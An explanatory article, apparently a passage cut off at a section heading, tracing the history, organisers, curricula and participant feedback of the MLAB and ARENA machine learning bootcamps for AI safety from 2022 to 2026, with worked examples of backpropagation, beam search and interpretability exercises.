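# MLAB and ARENA: two machine learning bootcamps for AI safety, 2022 to 2026

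## What the two bootcamps are and who started them

MLAB and ARENA are full-time courses that teach programmers to build and study neural networks so that they can do AI safety research. Redwood Research, an AI alignment research organisation, ran the three-week MLAB (Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp) twice in Berkeley, California, in January and August 2022. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a London course that lasts four to six weeks. Callum McDougall founded it, using much of MLAB's material, and it had run eight times by the summer of 2026.

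AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI. Both deal mainly with machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. The system is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Modern language models use a design called the transformer, and students on both courses write one from scratch.

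Nobody wrote the rules inside such a network, so researchers can't simply read them. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out the rules by explaining the network's behaviour through its internal computations. Evals are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. Interpretability was on the timetable from the first MLAB, but ARENA didn't add evals to its course until 2024.

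Both bootcamps resemble commercial coding schools, with weeks of full-time practice instead of a term of lectures. The participants in each run, called a cohort, spend most of the day pair programming, where two people solve an exercise together at one computer, while teaching assistants (TAs) answer questions. ARENA's cohorts usually finish with a capstone project, a short project of the participant's own, while MLAB set aside an optional extra week for projects.

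### The gap the courses set out to fill

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure announced the first MLAB in the autumn of 2021, offering to bring people interested in alignment up to speed with modern machine learning engineering. When Redwood Research advertised the second run in 2022, it asked for strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, enough to know what an eigenvector is and to pick up Jacobian matrices quickly. ARENA asked for nearly the same in the call for its second run, in April 2023. The bootcamps therefore had a fairly narrow gap to fill, since applicants could be good programmers who knew the mathematics and worried about AI but had never trained a transformer or studied how one works internally.

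In *ARENA 2.0*, their September 2023 report on the second run, O'Rourke and McDougall called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for starting a career in AI safety. They argued that universities lagged behind, and participants told them that undergraduate courses had not covered the transformer. Learning alone was hard, and the existing courses had too few places.

That diagnosis rests mostly on the organisers' own experience and on what participants told them, and the participants had chosen to apply for this kind of course. Demand for places is firmer evidence. Redwood had many more applicants than places for the first MLAB, and ARENA counted 571 applications for its eighth run, in 2026. This shows that people want the training, but not that they will find jobs afterwards. O'Rourke and McDougall conceded that posts at the leading safety labs were rare and highly competitive,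 though they thought there was enough demand for skilled people to make the course worthwhile.

The two courses also differed at first in the people they aimed to train. Redwood wanted future alignment researchers, but it also welcomed theorists who might never train a large model but would still benefit from knowing how real systems work. It told applicants they did not need to be sure about a long-term career in applied machine learning. ARENA's stated mission in 2023 was to prepare people for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety. By its ninth call for applicants, in 2026, ARENA was promising "the ML engineering skills, community, and confidence to contribute directly to technical AI safety", a broader goal that participants can meet without becoming research engineers.

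### MLAB's organisers and effective altruism

None of these skills is specific to safety. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who designed MLAB's curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, thought the ideal course for machine learning work outside Redwood would be "not that different". A graduate could use the same training at a company that only wanted more powerful AI. The organisers therefore had reason to care about applicants' motives as well as their ability, which helps explain whom they invited.

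Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Its members tend to compare causes by how much is at stake and how few people already work on them. Many have concluded for these reasons that risks from AI, including human extinction, deserve priority. For someone who accepts that reasoning, moving from ordinary software work into alignment research is a way to do good with their career.

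Redwood and Lightcone announced the first MLAB on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and said they expected to invite about 20 "technically talented effective altruists". They hoped for a mix of students, young professionals and people with a track record in alignment or EA. Redwood addressed its notice for the second run more broadly, to people interested in alignment, and said that those with no plans to work in EA could apply. But it also said that its selection would strongly favour people who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of EA, and it described working as a teaching assistant as a chance to "movement-build by teaching others".

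Ruggeri had co-founded App Academy, a commercial coding school that runs intensive courses for would-be software engineers. Shlegeris had been a student there, and recalled enjoying it despite being more experienced than the other students. That shared background probably influenced MLAB's format, although the connection isn't explicit in either notice. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, co-organised the January run. Redwood alone advertised the August run, and Max Nadeau, writing from a Redwood address, took applicants' questions.

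The notices show that Redwood and Lightcone recruited from the effective altruism movement and considered the bootcamp useful to it, but they are not evidence of what Ruggeri or Nadeau personally thought of the movement. The course stopped after August 2022. Redwood Research's page about MLAB lists the two runs and mentions no plans for a third.

### McDougall and the people who ran ARENA

McDougall was looking for this kind of training before MLAB's second run. On 24 April 2022, he posted on the EA Forum asking for comments on building skills in machine learning engineering for alignment. In September 2022, he invited people there to join an "AI Safety Accountability Programme".

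McDougall seems to have attended MLAB in between. In the discussion under the *ARENA 2.0* report, one of ARENA's organisers recalled quitting a job and starting to work on alignment full-time "after doing MLAB2", meaning the August 2022 run. The surviving text of the thread doesn't name the commenter, but it is almost certainly McDougall, because another participant in the same exchange credits "Callum" with the precautions that the organiser had just listed. "Doing" MLAB more likely means attending it than teaching it.

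There is no documented case of McDougall teaching at MLAB, or at WMLB or CamLAB, two later offshoots where he might have taught. In the call for its third run, ARENA named both offshoots as courses that taught versions of MLAB's curriculum. McDougall knew at least WMLB in some detail, since ARENA's answer to a WMLB graduate in 2023 compared WMLB with ARENA week by week, but familiarity with a curriculum is weak evidence of having taught it.

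In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall (2024) warned readers against crediting him with all of ARENA, "since so much of it existed before I started adding to it". ARENA nonetheless calls him its founder, and he calls himself that in his EA Forum profile. He also writes there that he spent about six months on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic before moving to similar work at Google DeepMind.

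His activity in effective altruism is well documented. He posted regularly on the movement's forum from April 2022, and in one comment there he copied a reply he had first given on a Slack workspace for EA groups. He and Kathryn O'Rourke, his co-author on the 2023 report, also titled one of its sections "Ability of other EA groups to run similar programs". The word "other" implies that they counted ARENA as an EA group too. One word in a heading is weak evidence, though they had no obvious reason to overstate the tie. Whether either of them would have called themselves an effective altruist is undocumented.

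ARENA reported a new team for its fourth run, in 2024, with James Fox as director, Chloe Li as programme lead and curriculum designer, James Hindmarch also on curriculum design, and Gracie Green in charge of operations. McDougall no longer taught throughout, and a rotating group of TAs took his place. For the fifth run, in 2025, ARENA reported that Hindmarch became programme lead, Joly Scriven took over operations and Fox moved to an advisory role. David Quarel was again head TA.

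The same four people held the same roles for the seventh and eighth runs. McDougall stayed involved as a TA on the fifth, seventh and eighth runs, and he wrote a new chapter on alignment science for the eighth.

Much less is on record about these later organisers' relation to effective altruism. Fox posted the call for the fourth run on the EA Forum, and Hindmarch posted the call for the seventh. These posts show where ARENA looked for applicants, but they are weak evidence of either man's convictions. There is even less on record about Li, Scriven and Quarel.

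### The runs

The table gives the dates of each run, or the announced dates where no later account confirms the exact days. From the third run onwards, ARENA's first week, on the basics of neural networks, was optional, so some participants attended for a week less than the length shown.

| Run | Dates | Length | City | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB, first run | 3–22 January 2022 (announced) | 3 weeks, plus an optional fourth | Berkeley | 28 |
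| MLAB, second run | August 2022 (announced start 15 August) | 3 weeks, plus an optional fourth (planned) | Berkeley | about 40 planned |
| ARENA 1.0 | No public record found; probably late 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 full-time |
| ARENA 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | 6 weeks | London | at least 16 |
| ARENA 3.0 | 8 January–2 February 2024 (announced) | 4 weeks | London | 11 |
| ARENA 4.0 | 2 September–4 October 2024 | 5 weeks | London | 33 |
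| ARENA 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | 5 weeks | London | 28 |
| ARENA 6.0 | From September 2025 | Probably 5 weeks | London | 27 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | 5 weeks | London | 29 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 5 weeks | London | 26 |
| ARENA 9.0 | 5 October–6 November 2026 (announced) | 5 weeks | London | about 30 planned |

The figure for ARENA 2.0 is the number of people who answered most questions in its exit survey, so the cohort may have been slightly larger. ARENA says the sixth run started in London in September. The year is inferred from the runs before and after it, and ARENA already counted six runs when it advertised the seventh on 30 September 2025. The length is inferred from ARENA's remark that the seventh run had essentially the same structure.

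No call for applicants, exact dates or venue for ARENA 1.0 has turned up, and London is only a guess based on later runs. In the same comment thread where he apparently mentioned attending MLAB, McDougall described ARENA's first run as "about a year old" and said it had only five full-time participants. The thread is below a report from late September 2023, which suggests the run took place in autumn 2022, within weeks or months of MLAB's second run. It had certainly happened by 17 April 2023, when McDougall invited applications for a "second iteration".

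ARENA 9.0 probably went ahead, but I had found no published account of it by early December 2026. Applications closed on 12 July, and the announced dates have passed. The lack of a report so soon after the end of a run is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because O'Rourke and McDougall took almost three months to publish their report on ARENA 2.0.

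## How MLAB taught machine learning

People at MLAB learned mostly by writing their own versions of well-known neural networks and of the software that trains them. They worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, five days a week with an optional sixth, and also had daily lectures and readings. When Redwood Research advertised the second run, it advised applicants not to have other commitments during the program and warned them that not everyone would finish the curriculum. It cared more that they understood the material deeply than that they finished it.

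MLAB took its format from App Academy, where Buck Shlegeris had studied at 19. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he and Greenblatt discussed what he had wanted to copy. People learning to program often get stuck on small, annoying problems, but Shlegeris found that he could keep working for most of the day when others nearby helped him past them. He also remembered how badly his fellow students needed the course to succeed. One was a wedding photographer from Minnesota who was struggling to earn a living. MLAB could provide similar help, but it probably couldn't put its students under the same pressure to succeed.

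MLAB participants worked in pairs and got help from their partners and the TAs. Redwood Research expected TAs to know the material already or to have a month free beforehand to study all of it, so some may have been only weeks ahead of the people they taught. Max Nadeau of Redwood told one enquirer that someone with little machine learning experience was unlikely to get a TA job and would fit better as a participant. For the first run, Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure promised participants desktop computers with the software already installed, sparing them the setup that often takes up the first day.

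### The first week

Before the course, participants practised array programming in PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. In array programming, a programmer can double a million numbers with one instruction for the whole array instead of a loop that handles each number in turn. This suits graphics chips, which do most of the arithmetic in neural networks and are fast because they can work on thousands of numbers at once.

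Participants began week one by building a renderer, a program that turns the description of a scene into a picture. Rendering isn't AI, but it is good practice for machine learning because it repeats nearly the same calculation for every pixel. Participants then built ResNet, a network that classifies images. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Participants wrote every layer themselves and loaded the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, from a trained copy.

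Participants also tried to find out what the finished ResNet was responding to. One technique, which a participant later wrote about, starts with random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. Adjusting each pixel separately produced nothing like a natural image. The participant got somewhat closer by building the image out of smooth waves.

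The rest of the week covered training. Participants wrote a small clone of PyTorch, concentrating on backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. For example, suppose a network with a single weight w multiplies its input x by w to predict y, and the loss, which measures its error, is L = (wx − y)². Let w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5.

| Operation | Result | What the code must record | Rate at which L changes with the result |
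|---|---|---|---|
| p = wx | 6 | The inputs w = 2 and x = 3 | 2 |
| e = p − y | 1 | The inputs p and y | 2 |
| L = e² | 1 | The input e = 1 | 1 |

The forward pass runs down the table and gives a prediction of 6, an error of 1 and a loss of 1. The backward pass starts from the loss and runs up. Squaring the error makes L change 2e times as fast as e, which here is twice as fast. The error changes as fast as the prediction, because subtracting y doesn't affect the rate. The prediction changes three times as fast as w, because x is 3. Multiplying these rates gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, the gradient of the loss with respect to w.

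As it calculates the loss, a participant's code therefore has to record each operation, where its inputs came from and any values that the backward pass will need, such as the 3 in this example. It then goes through those records in reverse. If the same weight appears in several places, the code adds up the gradients from all of them. In a real network the inputs and outputs are arrays, so the rate of change at each step becomes a Jacobian matrix, a table showing how fast each output changes with each input. This is why Redwood wanted applicants who could pick up Jacobians quickly.

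Once the code has the gradient, an optimiser uses it to change the weights. The simplest one that participants wrote was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples and moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. Too large a step can increase the loss. If the programmer multiplies the gradient of 6 by 0.1, w falls from 2 to 1.4 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. With 0.2 instead, w overshoots to 0.8 and the loss rises to 6.76. This multiplier is a hyperparameter, a setting the programmer chooses before training. Participants used remote computers to search for good hyperparameters for a simple network.

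On the optional day, participants could write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and compare their speed with that of PyTorch's own kernels. O'Rourke and McDougall later included MLAB's ResNet and backpropagation exercises in ARENA's 2023 course.

### Transformers, large models and rewards

In the second week, participants wrote two transformers from scratch, BERT and GPT-2. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word from the words before it. In one participant's saved solutions, BERT falls on the first day of the week and GPT on the third.

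GPT-2 only gives probabilities for the next word, so generating a sentence requires a method for choosing words. Participants implemented beam search, which keeps several possible continuations going at once. For example, the most likely first word might have a probability of 0.6, but its best continuation only 0.3, which gives the pair a probability of 0.18. A less likely first word, at 0.4, might have a continuation at 0.9, which gives 0.36. A beam search that keeps both first words finds this better pair, which a program would miss if it always took the most likely next word.

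Participants also fine-tuned the two models, which means they continued training them on a narrower task. They trained BERT to sort text into categories and GPT-2 to write like a particular collection of texts. They also tried interpretability techniques on GPT-2.

Large models need more than one processor, and participants learned three ways to divide the work. In data parallelism, each processor trains a copy of the whole model on different examples, and the processors then combine their gradients. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different processors, and tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer among processors. The last two, taught in week three, are useful when a model is too big to fit on one processor.

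Week three also covered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Participants implemented a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. They also used policy gradients, which make an action more likely when good results follow it. They then applied reinforcement learning to language models, where the action is choosing the next word.

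The participant who wrote about the image experiments did this with a reward that increased with the number of full stops a language model wrote. Before the training, the model continued "Good morning" with text on many different subjects. Afterwards, three out of ten continuations were mostly strings of full stops, as intended, but most of the others read like political news, with references to President Trump or the European Union. The participant wondered whether news stories contain more full stops because their sentences are shorter, but didn't find this explanation very convincing.

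The course went beyond the plan that Redwood and Lightcone had announced in November 2021. They had planned to spend the third week training transformers on different tasks and analysing the experiments. Their outline didn't mention reinforcement learning or interpretability, though they said the curriculum was still in flux. When the course ran, all three weeks included interpretability. Redwood expected to teach it more systematically in the second run, because its staff had spent the intervening months researching transformers. Redwood was also considering including more mathematics.

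The optional fourth week was for final projects and question sessions with alignment researchers. It was the only part of the timetable in which participants clearly had their own problems to work on.

### Checking code against a known answer

Mistakes in neural network code are hard to notice. A faulty program often runs without an error message, and the network may still learn, but less than it should. A beginner who gets poor results can't easily tell whether the code is wrong, the settings are bad or the task is hard.

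Rebuilding a known model makes mistakes easier to find. After writing their own version of BERT, participants loaded the published model's weights into it. If the code is right, it should produce the same outputs as the published model for the same sentence, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the outputs differ, participants can compare the intermediate values in the two programs. If a component receives the same inputs in both programs but produces different outputs, the mistake is in that component.

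Participants could check the backpropagation exercise in a similar way. In the earlier example, raising w from 2 to 2.001 raises the loss from 1 to about 1.006. The loss rises about six times as much as w, which matches the calculated gradient. Participants could also run the same calculation in PyTorch and compare the result with their clone's.

Matching outputs doesn't prove that everything works. For example, this test can't detect badly chosen starting weights for training, because the published weights replace them. The fine-tuning exercises would have caught some other mistakes in training code, but participants had no equally exact answer to compare their results with.

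Shlegeris said he taught through small exercises mainly because they give quick feedback. He thought people learned much faster this way than by reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones. A reader may misunderstand a paper without noticing, while someone replicating a whole paper will eventually discover the mistake, but perhaps only after days of work, all of which they then have to search to find it. Shlegeris added that the choice probably also reflected some slightly unusual beliefs he held about how to do machine learning research, though he said many of the researchers he had talked to mostly agreed with him.

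The drawback is that somebody else has already decided what to build and knows that it can work. In research, much of the effort goes into choosing a question and noticing that an approach has failed, and there is no published answer to compare with. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* recommends replacing ARENA's teaching with short research sprints, in which participants would work on questions set by mentors and get direct guidance from active researchers. A sprint would give more practice at research, but a participant who can't yet write a working transformer would probably spend much of it fixing code.

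Redwood combined the two approaches soon after the second MLAB. In late 2022 it recruited for REMIX, a programme in which 30 to 50 people would spend at least a month on mechanistic interpretability research. Redwood modelled the first week on MLAB, with pair programming and a prepared curriculum. Participants would reproduce several of Redwood's existing findings, including how a small model judges whether brackets balance, and then work in small groups on model behaviours that nobody had explained yet. This seems a better balance for people who already know the basics, but REMIX expected participants to be comfortable with PyTorch or a similar library, a skill MLAB was meant to teach.

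### Why the course had so little about alignment

Participants in the first run told Redwood they were surprised that the main curriculum didn't contain more about alignment. They had question sessions with alignment researchers and discussed alignment a lot among themselves. The timetable also had an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Nearly everything else covered building and understanding machine learning systems in general.

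This was deliberate. Shlegeris argued that alignment research on such systems "basically just requires the same skills as understanding these systems more generally". He thought people might as well study the systems directly and apply what they learned to alignment later. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which he emphasised throughout because he thought it was a good way to understand the systems and useful for many kinds of alignment research.

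Shlegeris's aims for the bootcamp also help to explain the choice. He later said in the podcast that about 70% of the motivation was to help people who were already interested in AI safety get jobs in it and do them better. Drawing in newcomers mattered less, and people who already cared about alignment had less need of a course explaining why it mattered. The percentage is a rough guide, since Shlegeris misremembered the date and size of the first run.

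For the practical side of research, the argument is convincing. Someone investigating whether a model is deceiving its users still has to run the model, read its internal values, change some of them and check that the code does what they intended. Redwood's requirements for REMIX fit this view. Redwood asked for programming and linear algebra, but not alignment theory, and required anyone who didn't understand transformers to work through materials on building one. The full-stop experiment also shows that an ordinary exercise can teach something about alignment. The model changed in a way that its reward gave no reason to expect, and the participant called the result eye-opening.

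But REMIX also required a skill that PyTorch exercises don't obviously teach. Redwood said that for people who could already code and do the mathematics, the core skill was a kind of rigorous curiosity, a drive to think of every way a model might be doing something and to narrow down the possibilities by experiment. It was keen on people who had done empirical science in any field, including economics and biology.

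Redwood's early research shows how much this matters. Its staff could build transformers, but Greenblatt said that many of their mistakes in interpretability came from "just generically not being very good researchers". They had poor instincts about when to give up and how to produce a quick first version. Shlegeris had similar regrets about an earlier project, in which Redwood tried to stop a language model from ever continuing a story with an injury. He wished Redwood had begun with a month-long project, so that it could learn from its mistakes without losing much time.

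These are failings of general research judgement that a researcher in any area of machine learning could have, so they don't contradict what Shlegeris said about alignment in 2022. Another of his regrets does count against it, because it concerns thinking that is specific to AI safety. He now thinks Redwood should have worked out in more detail how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan would need, and that it would then have chosen quite different projects. Shlegeris was therefore mostly right about the skills needed to carry out an alignment experiment, but those skills aren't enough to choose one worth doing. Three weeks may have been too short to teach participants how to choose as well, but the question sessions and optional project week at least gave them a chance to start learning.

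### What participants thought of it

Redwood surveyed participants at the end of the January run and reported that they rated it highly. Asked what had surprised them, participants often said that the course was more useful than they had expected, and many mentioned how much they liked the focus on building things. Several had worried that they knew too much or too little machine learning but found the material valuable anyway. After the second run, Redwood asked participants how likely they were to recommend future MLABs to a friend or colleague, and the average answer was 9.2 out of 10.

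This is good evidence that people enjoyed MLAB and thought it worth their time, but much weaker evidence of how much they learned. People can recommend a course because they liked the other participants or the teaching, whether or not they can now debug a transformer. Redwood didn't report testing participants' skills before and after, or comparing them with similar people who had spent three weeks studying alone. It had also chosen participants who wanted this training, paid their costs and gone on to hire some of them, which may have made their answers kinder. It published both sets of results in advertisements for its next programme.

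The comments about surprise are more informative than the score because they concern particular features of the course. If people with quite different backgrounds found the exercises useful, Redwood had probably set them at a suitable difficulty, or made them long enough that nobody ran out of things to do. Few participants seem to have published detailed accounts. Shlegeris thought that Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, had found MLAB helpful, but this is not her own account.

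### Why it stopped after two runs

Redwood never announced that it was ending MLAB. In May 2022 it said that future bootcamps were "very much on the table". That autumn someone noticed how much the REMIX training week resembled MLAB and asked whether one was replacing the other. Redwood replied that it had no concrete plans either way. The MLAB page on Redwood's website gives no reason why the bootcamps stopped.

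A change in Redwood's priorities is a more plausible explanation than disappointment with the course. Participants had rated the second run highly, and Shlegeris still thinks that MLAB went pretty well. REMIX could train and attract possible recruits, as MLAB had, while also producing research.

Then Redwood lost confidence in the research that REMIX was meant to expand. Its staff had developed a way to measure how well an explanation accounted for a model's behaviour, and published explanations scored worse than the staff had expected. Shlegeris remembers becoming steadily more doubtful, during a week's break in REMIX in about December 2022, that mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. In the first half of 2023, Redwood was looking for problems where access to a model's internals gave a clear advantage over simpler methods.

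That only partly explains the end of MLAB, because most of its curriculum had little to do with interpretability and would have remained just as useful. But a small organisation reconsidering its research had less reason to spend months preparing a course for other people, especially if it was no longer sure what it would hire them to do. This is an inference from the timing.

In 2022, several people commenting on the announcement of MLAB's second run asked for the material so that they could study it on their own, and one was considering organising an unofficial version in Finland. The curriculum wasn't public at the time, but people can now request access to it through Redwood's page, even though the course has ended.

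## How MLAB's exercises and format reached ARENA

Callum McDougall probably brought MLAB's exercises to ARENA. He almost certainly attended the second MLAB in August 2022, and in *How ARENA course material gets made* he recalls a talk there about a piece of interpretability research that he later turned into ARENA exercises. ARENA's first run started within weeks, in October. Several groups held shorter versions of MLAB that winter, which may have influenced ARENA's second run, ARENA 2.0, in 2023, but they came too late to be how the exercises first reached ARENA.

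The October date comes from *ARENA-work*, Cody Rushing's collection of exercises from the "2022 Virtual ARENA program". At least some people therefore took the first run online, which makes it less likely that the run was held in London. The five full-time participants McDougall remembered could have met in person while others followed remotely, or everyone could have been online.

Rushing began with convolutional networks, a type of image network, and then built one, a 34-layer ResNet. Rushing later attempted GPT-2, which still wasn't working properly on 8 November. ResNet and GPT-2 were both MLAB projects. But Rushing also built a small transformer to reverse sequences of numbers, then generated imitation Shakespeare and replicated scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. These three exercises come from a different course, by the researcher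 Jacob Hilton, and appear in the same order in hollymandel, *deep learning curriculum solutions*.

### Hilton's deep learning curriculum

Hilton wrote the curriculum for people who know the basics of deep learning and want to work on aligning language models. It has nine topics: transformers, scaling laws, training at scale, optimisation, modelling objectives, reinforcement learning, alignment, interpretability, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Students read papers on each topic and then do an exercise, usually without a teacher.

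A self-taught student who writes online as ziyuewang25 spent about 134 hours on seven of the topics and finished six. The curriculum has no standard solutions, so it was hard to tell whether an answer was right. For the alignment topic, the student trained a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answers people prefer. The trained model did no better than the original. The student suspected that the model and dataset were too small, but could not check this against a reference solution.

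MLAB designed its exercises to avoid this problem, since participants could usually compare their code with a working model. The student found ARENA helpful because it gave more instruction, and spent 11 hours on its reinforcement learning material and about 25 on Hilton's exercise. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests why McDougall might have wanted to combine Hilton's topics, which mattered for language models, with MLAB's way of teaching in steps small enough to check.

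### The shorter versions of MLAB

Redwood hadn't published MLAB's curriculum, but other organisers were soon using it. The first imitation may have borrowed only the format. Aalto EA, an effective altruism group in Finland, held a bootcamp from 16 to 26 August 2022, at the same time as the second MLAB. The Aalto organiser had wanted to go to Berkeley but couldn't because of visa problems, and *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection* describes the decision to replicate the whole environment in Finland instead.

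The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a new organisation supporting students around Boston, Massachusetts, organised the Winter ML Bootcamp (WMLB) using MLAB's curriculum. Applications closed on 4 December 2022. The bootcamp seems to have run in both Boston and Berkeley before 9 February 2023, when *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (hannah, 2023) mentioned bootcamps in those cities earlier that year.

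McDougall taught at WMLB, an MLAB offshoot, though perhaps only informally. He recalls explaining the research from the MLAB talk to participants in Boston. But a WMLB graduate later told ARENA that the course hadn't covered that research. The graduate may have attended in Berkeley, or McDougall's explanation may not have been part of the official curriculum.

A separate winter camp ran in Cambridge, England, from 2 to 10 January 2023. In *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK*, Barnard, Hardie and colleagues planned to cover material from MLAB's first two weeks. The camp had 125 applicants for 20 places. Rudolf Laine, one of the mentors, had learned the material at the original MLAB. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub then scheduled a two-week successor, CaMLAB, to end on 8 April, nine days before ARENA advertised its second run.

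The Oxford version came too late to influence ARENA 2.0. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* first proposed mid-September 2023, and Rio P later confirmed the dates as 23 September to 7 October, almost three months after ARENA 2.0 ended. The organisers wanted about ten participants and planned to shorten MLAB to two weeks in much the same way as WMLB had, so their timetable is a useful guide to what WMLB probably covered. It has the renderer, ResNet, backpropagation and GPT in the first week and interpretability and reinforcement learning in the second, but leaves out BERT and parallel training.

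### ARENA's first week

O'Rourke and McDougall named three sources for ARENA 2.0's curriculum: Hilton's course, MLAB and feedback from ARENA's first run. They didn't say which exercises came from which source, or what the feedback had changed. In 2024, McDougall thanked everyone who had worked on the two MLABs "because those exercises underpin most of the first chapter of material". This is the strongest evidence of borrowing, because McDougall wrote or assembled much of the course and had no obvious reason to credit others for his own work.

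McDougall had given a similar account before ARENA 2.0 started. In the comments on ARENA's April 2023 call for applicants, the WMLB graduate asked which day to join. He replied that the first week of WMLB or MLAB mapped "quite closely" onto ARENA's, and suggested starting partway through the second week. The only exceptions he listed were things ARENA had added. These were PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles the repetitive parts of training code, and some general programming habits, such as testing and debugging in the VSCode editor, checking the types of data that functions receive and using GPT for help.

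The exercises themselves support this. The renderer is the best evidence, because few people designing a machine learning course from scratch would start with one. Both courses also cover backpropagation and convolutional networks, but this is much weaker evidence because any introduction to neural networks is likely to include them. In *ARENA learning experience*, ziyuewang25 reports that the renderer was the first exercise in the ARENA material they used, though they skipped it as too advanced to be necessary.

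The next exercise used `as_strided`, a PyTorch function that CaMLAB also spent part of a day on. A convolution slides a small filter along an image or a list of numbers. For example, a filter that adds neighbouring pairs turns the list 1, 2, 3, 4 into 3, 5, 7. With `as_strided`, a programmer can treat the original list as three overlapping rows, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), without copying any numbers, and PyTorch can then process all the rows at once. Many courses just use PyTorch's built-in convolution, so this overlap is another sign that ARENA and the MLAB offshoots shared material.

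These acknowledgements credit MLAB for a whole chapter without specifying which exercises came from it. The front page of ARENA 2.0's code repository summarises every chapter but doesn't mention MLAB, so it is unclear how much of MLAB's code McDougall kept and how much he rewrote.

### The two courses compared

The MLAB column below follows the January 2022 schedule in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck Shlegeris and Nadeau, 2022). Shlegeris and Nadeau expected to teach interpretability more systematically in the second run, which McDougall attended, so some of the expansion may have begun there. "Apparently dropped" means that a topic is missing from ARENA's outlines, though it may have survived as optional material.

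| Topic | MLAB, January 2022 | ARENA 2.0, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array programming | Renderer | Ray tracer, a type of renderer | Kept |
| Image networks | ResNet with trained weights | Convolutions, then ResNet with trained weights | Kept |
| Backpropagation | Small clone of PyTorch | Participants' own backpropagation code | Kept |
| Optimisation | Optimisers and hyperparameter searches | The same topics | Kept |
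| Programming tools | Not listed | PyTorch Lightning, type checking, debugging, help from GPT | New |
| Graphics chips | Optional day writing CUDA kernels | General introduction | CUDA day apparently dropped |
| BERT | Built and fine-tuned | Not listed | Apparently dropped |
| GPT-2 | Built and fine-tuned | Built; training and sampling from transformers | Kept |
| Interpretability | Exercises in all three weeks | Most of an eight-day chapter shared with transformers | Expanded |
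| Reinforcement learning | DQN, policy gradients, language models | Seven days, adding simpler methods, PPO and RLHF | Expanded |
| Training large models | Three kinds of parallelism | Four days, adding ready-made libraries and compression | Expanded |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Optional day | Not listed | Apparently dropped |

ARENA spent eight days on transformers and interpretability, more than half the length of MLAB's compulsory timetable. Four of those days were compulsory, and participants could choose among several sets of exercises for the other four. Much of the material came from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had published tutorial notebooks and TransformerLens, a software library for examining the inside of language models. Participants used TransformerLens to find induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. For example, if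 "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time it reaches "Ada".

At MLAB, McDougall had heard a talk about research on indirect object identification. Given "After Priya and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", a language model should predict "Priya", and researchers had worked out in a paper which parts of GPT-2 make this kind of prediction. The talk gave McDougall a basic understanding, but he built the exercises from one of Nanda's notebooks and his own replication of the paper.

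Most of the coding was for path patching, which tests whether one part of a model affects another. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces the signal along one route with the signal from the other prompt, and measures how much the prediction changes. McDougall found many versions of the technique, some quite complicated, so he made the simplest the first exercise. It tests how a single component directly affects the model's final internal state, just before it predicts a word. MLAB introduced him to the subject, but the exercises draw more on Nanda and on McDougall's own work.

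Other parts of the chapter had different origins. McDougall began the material on superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with a notebook from Anthropic. His early versions only removed a few lines from its code for participants to fill in. ARENA participants also studied the bracket-balancing model that Redwood had researched, but it's unclear whether that exercise came through MLAB.

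The origins of the last two taught chapters are harder to separate. David Quarel worked on many of the reinforcement learning sections. Hilton's exercises include PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps training stable by limiting how much a system's behaviour changes with each update. MLAB's January schedule doesn't list PPO, so ARENA's PPO material may have come from Hilton. But the Oxford timetable does list it, so the second MLAB may have taught it too. ARENA's "Training at Scale" chapter has the same title as one of Hilton's topics, but MLAB had also covered much of the same material.

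ARENA hadn't inherited these two chapters ready-made. Five weeks before ARENA 2.0 began, it was still looking for people to help design parts of them. O'Rourke and McDougall reported that participants' median rating for how well the material was structured was 9 out of 10 for the transformer and interpretability chapter, 6 for reinforcement learning, and 5 for training at scale. They thought much of the difference came from fewer people having tested the later material.

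Participants who had hoped to learn RLHF or large-scale training also complained that the exercises relied on existing libraries, which hid the details they needed to understand. They wanted to build more from first principles, as people had at MLAB, and O'Rourke and McDougall agreed to move in that direction. These complaints were about the point on which ARENA had moved away from MLAB. But the ratings don't prove MLAB's method was better, because the subjects differ in difficulty and the best-rated chapter owed a lot to Nanda.

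### A longer course with more choice

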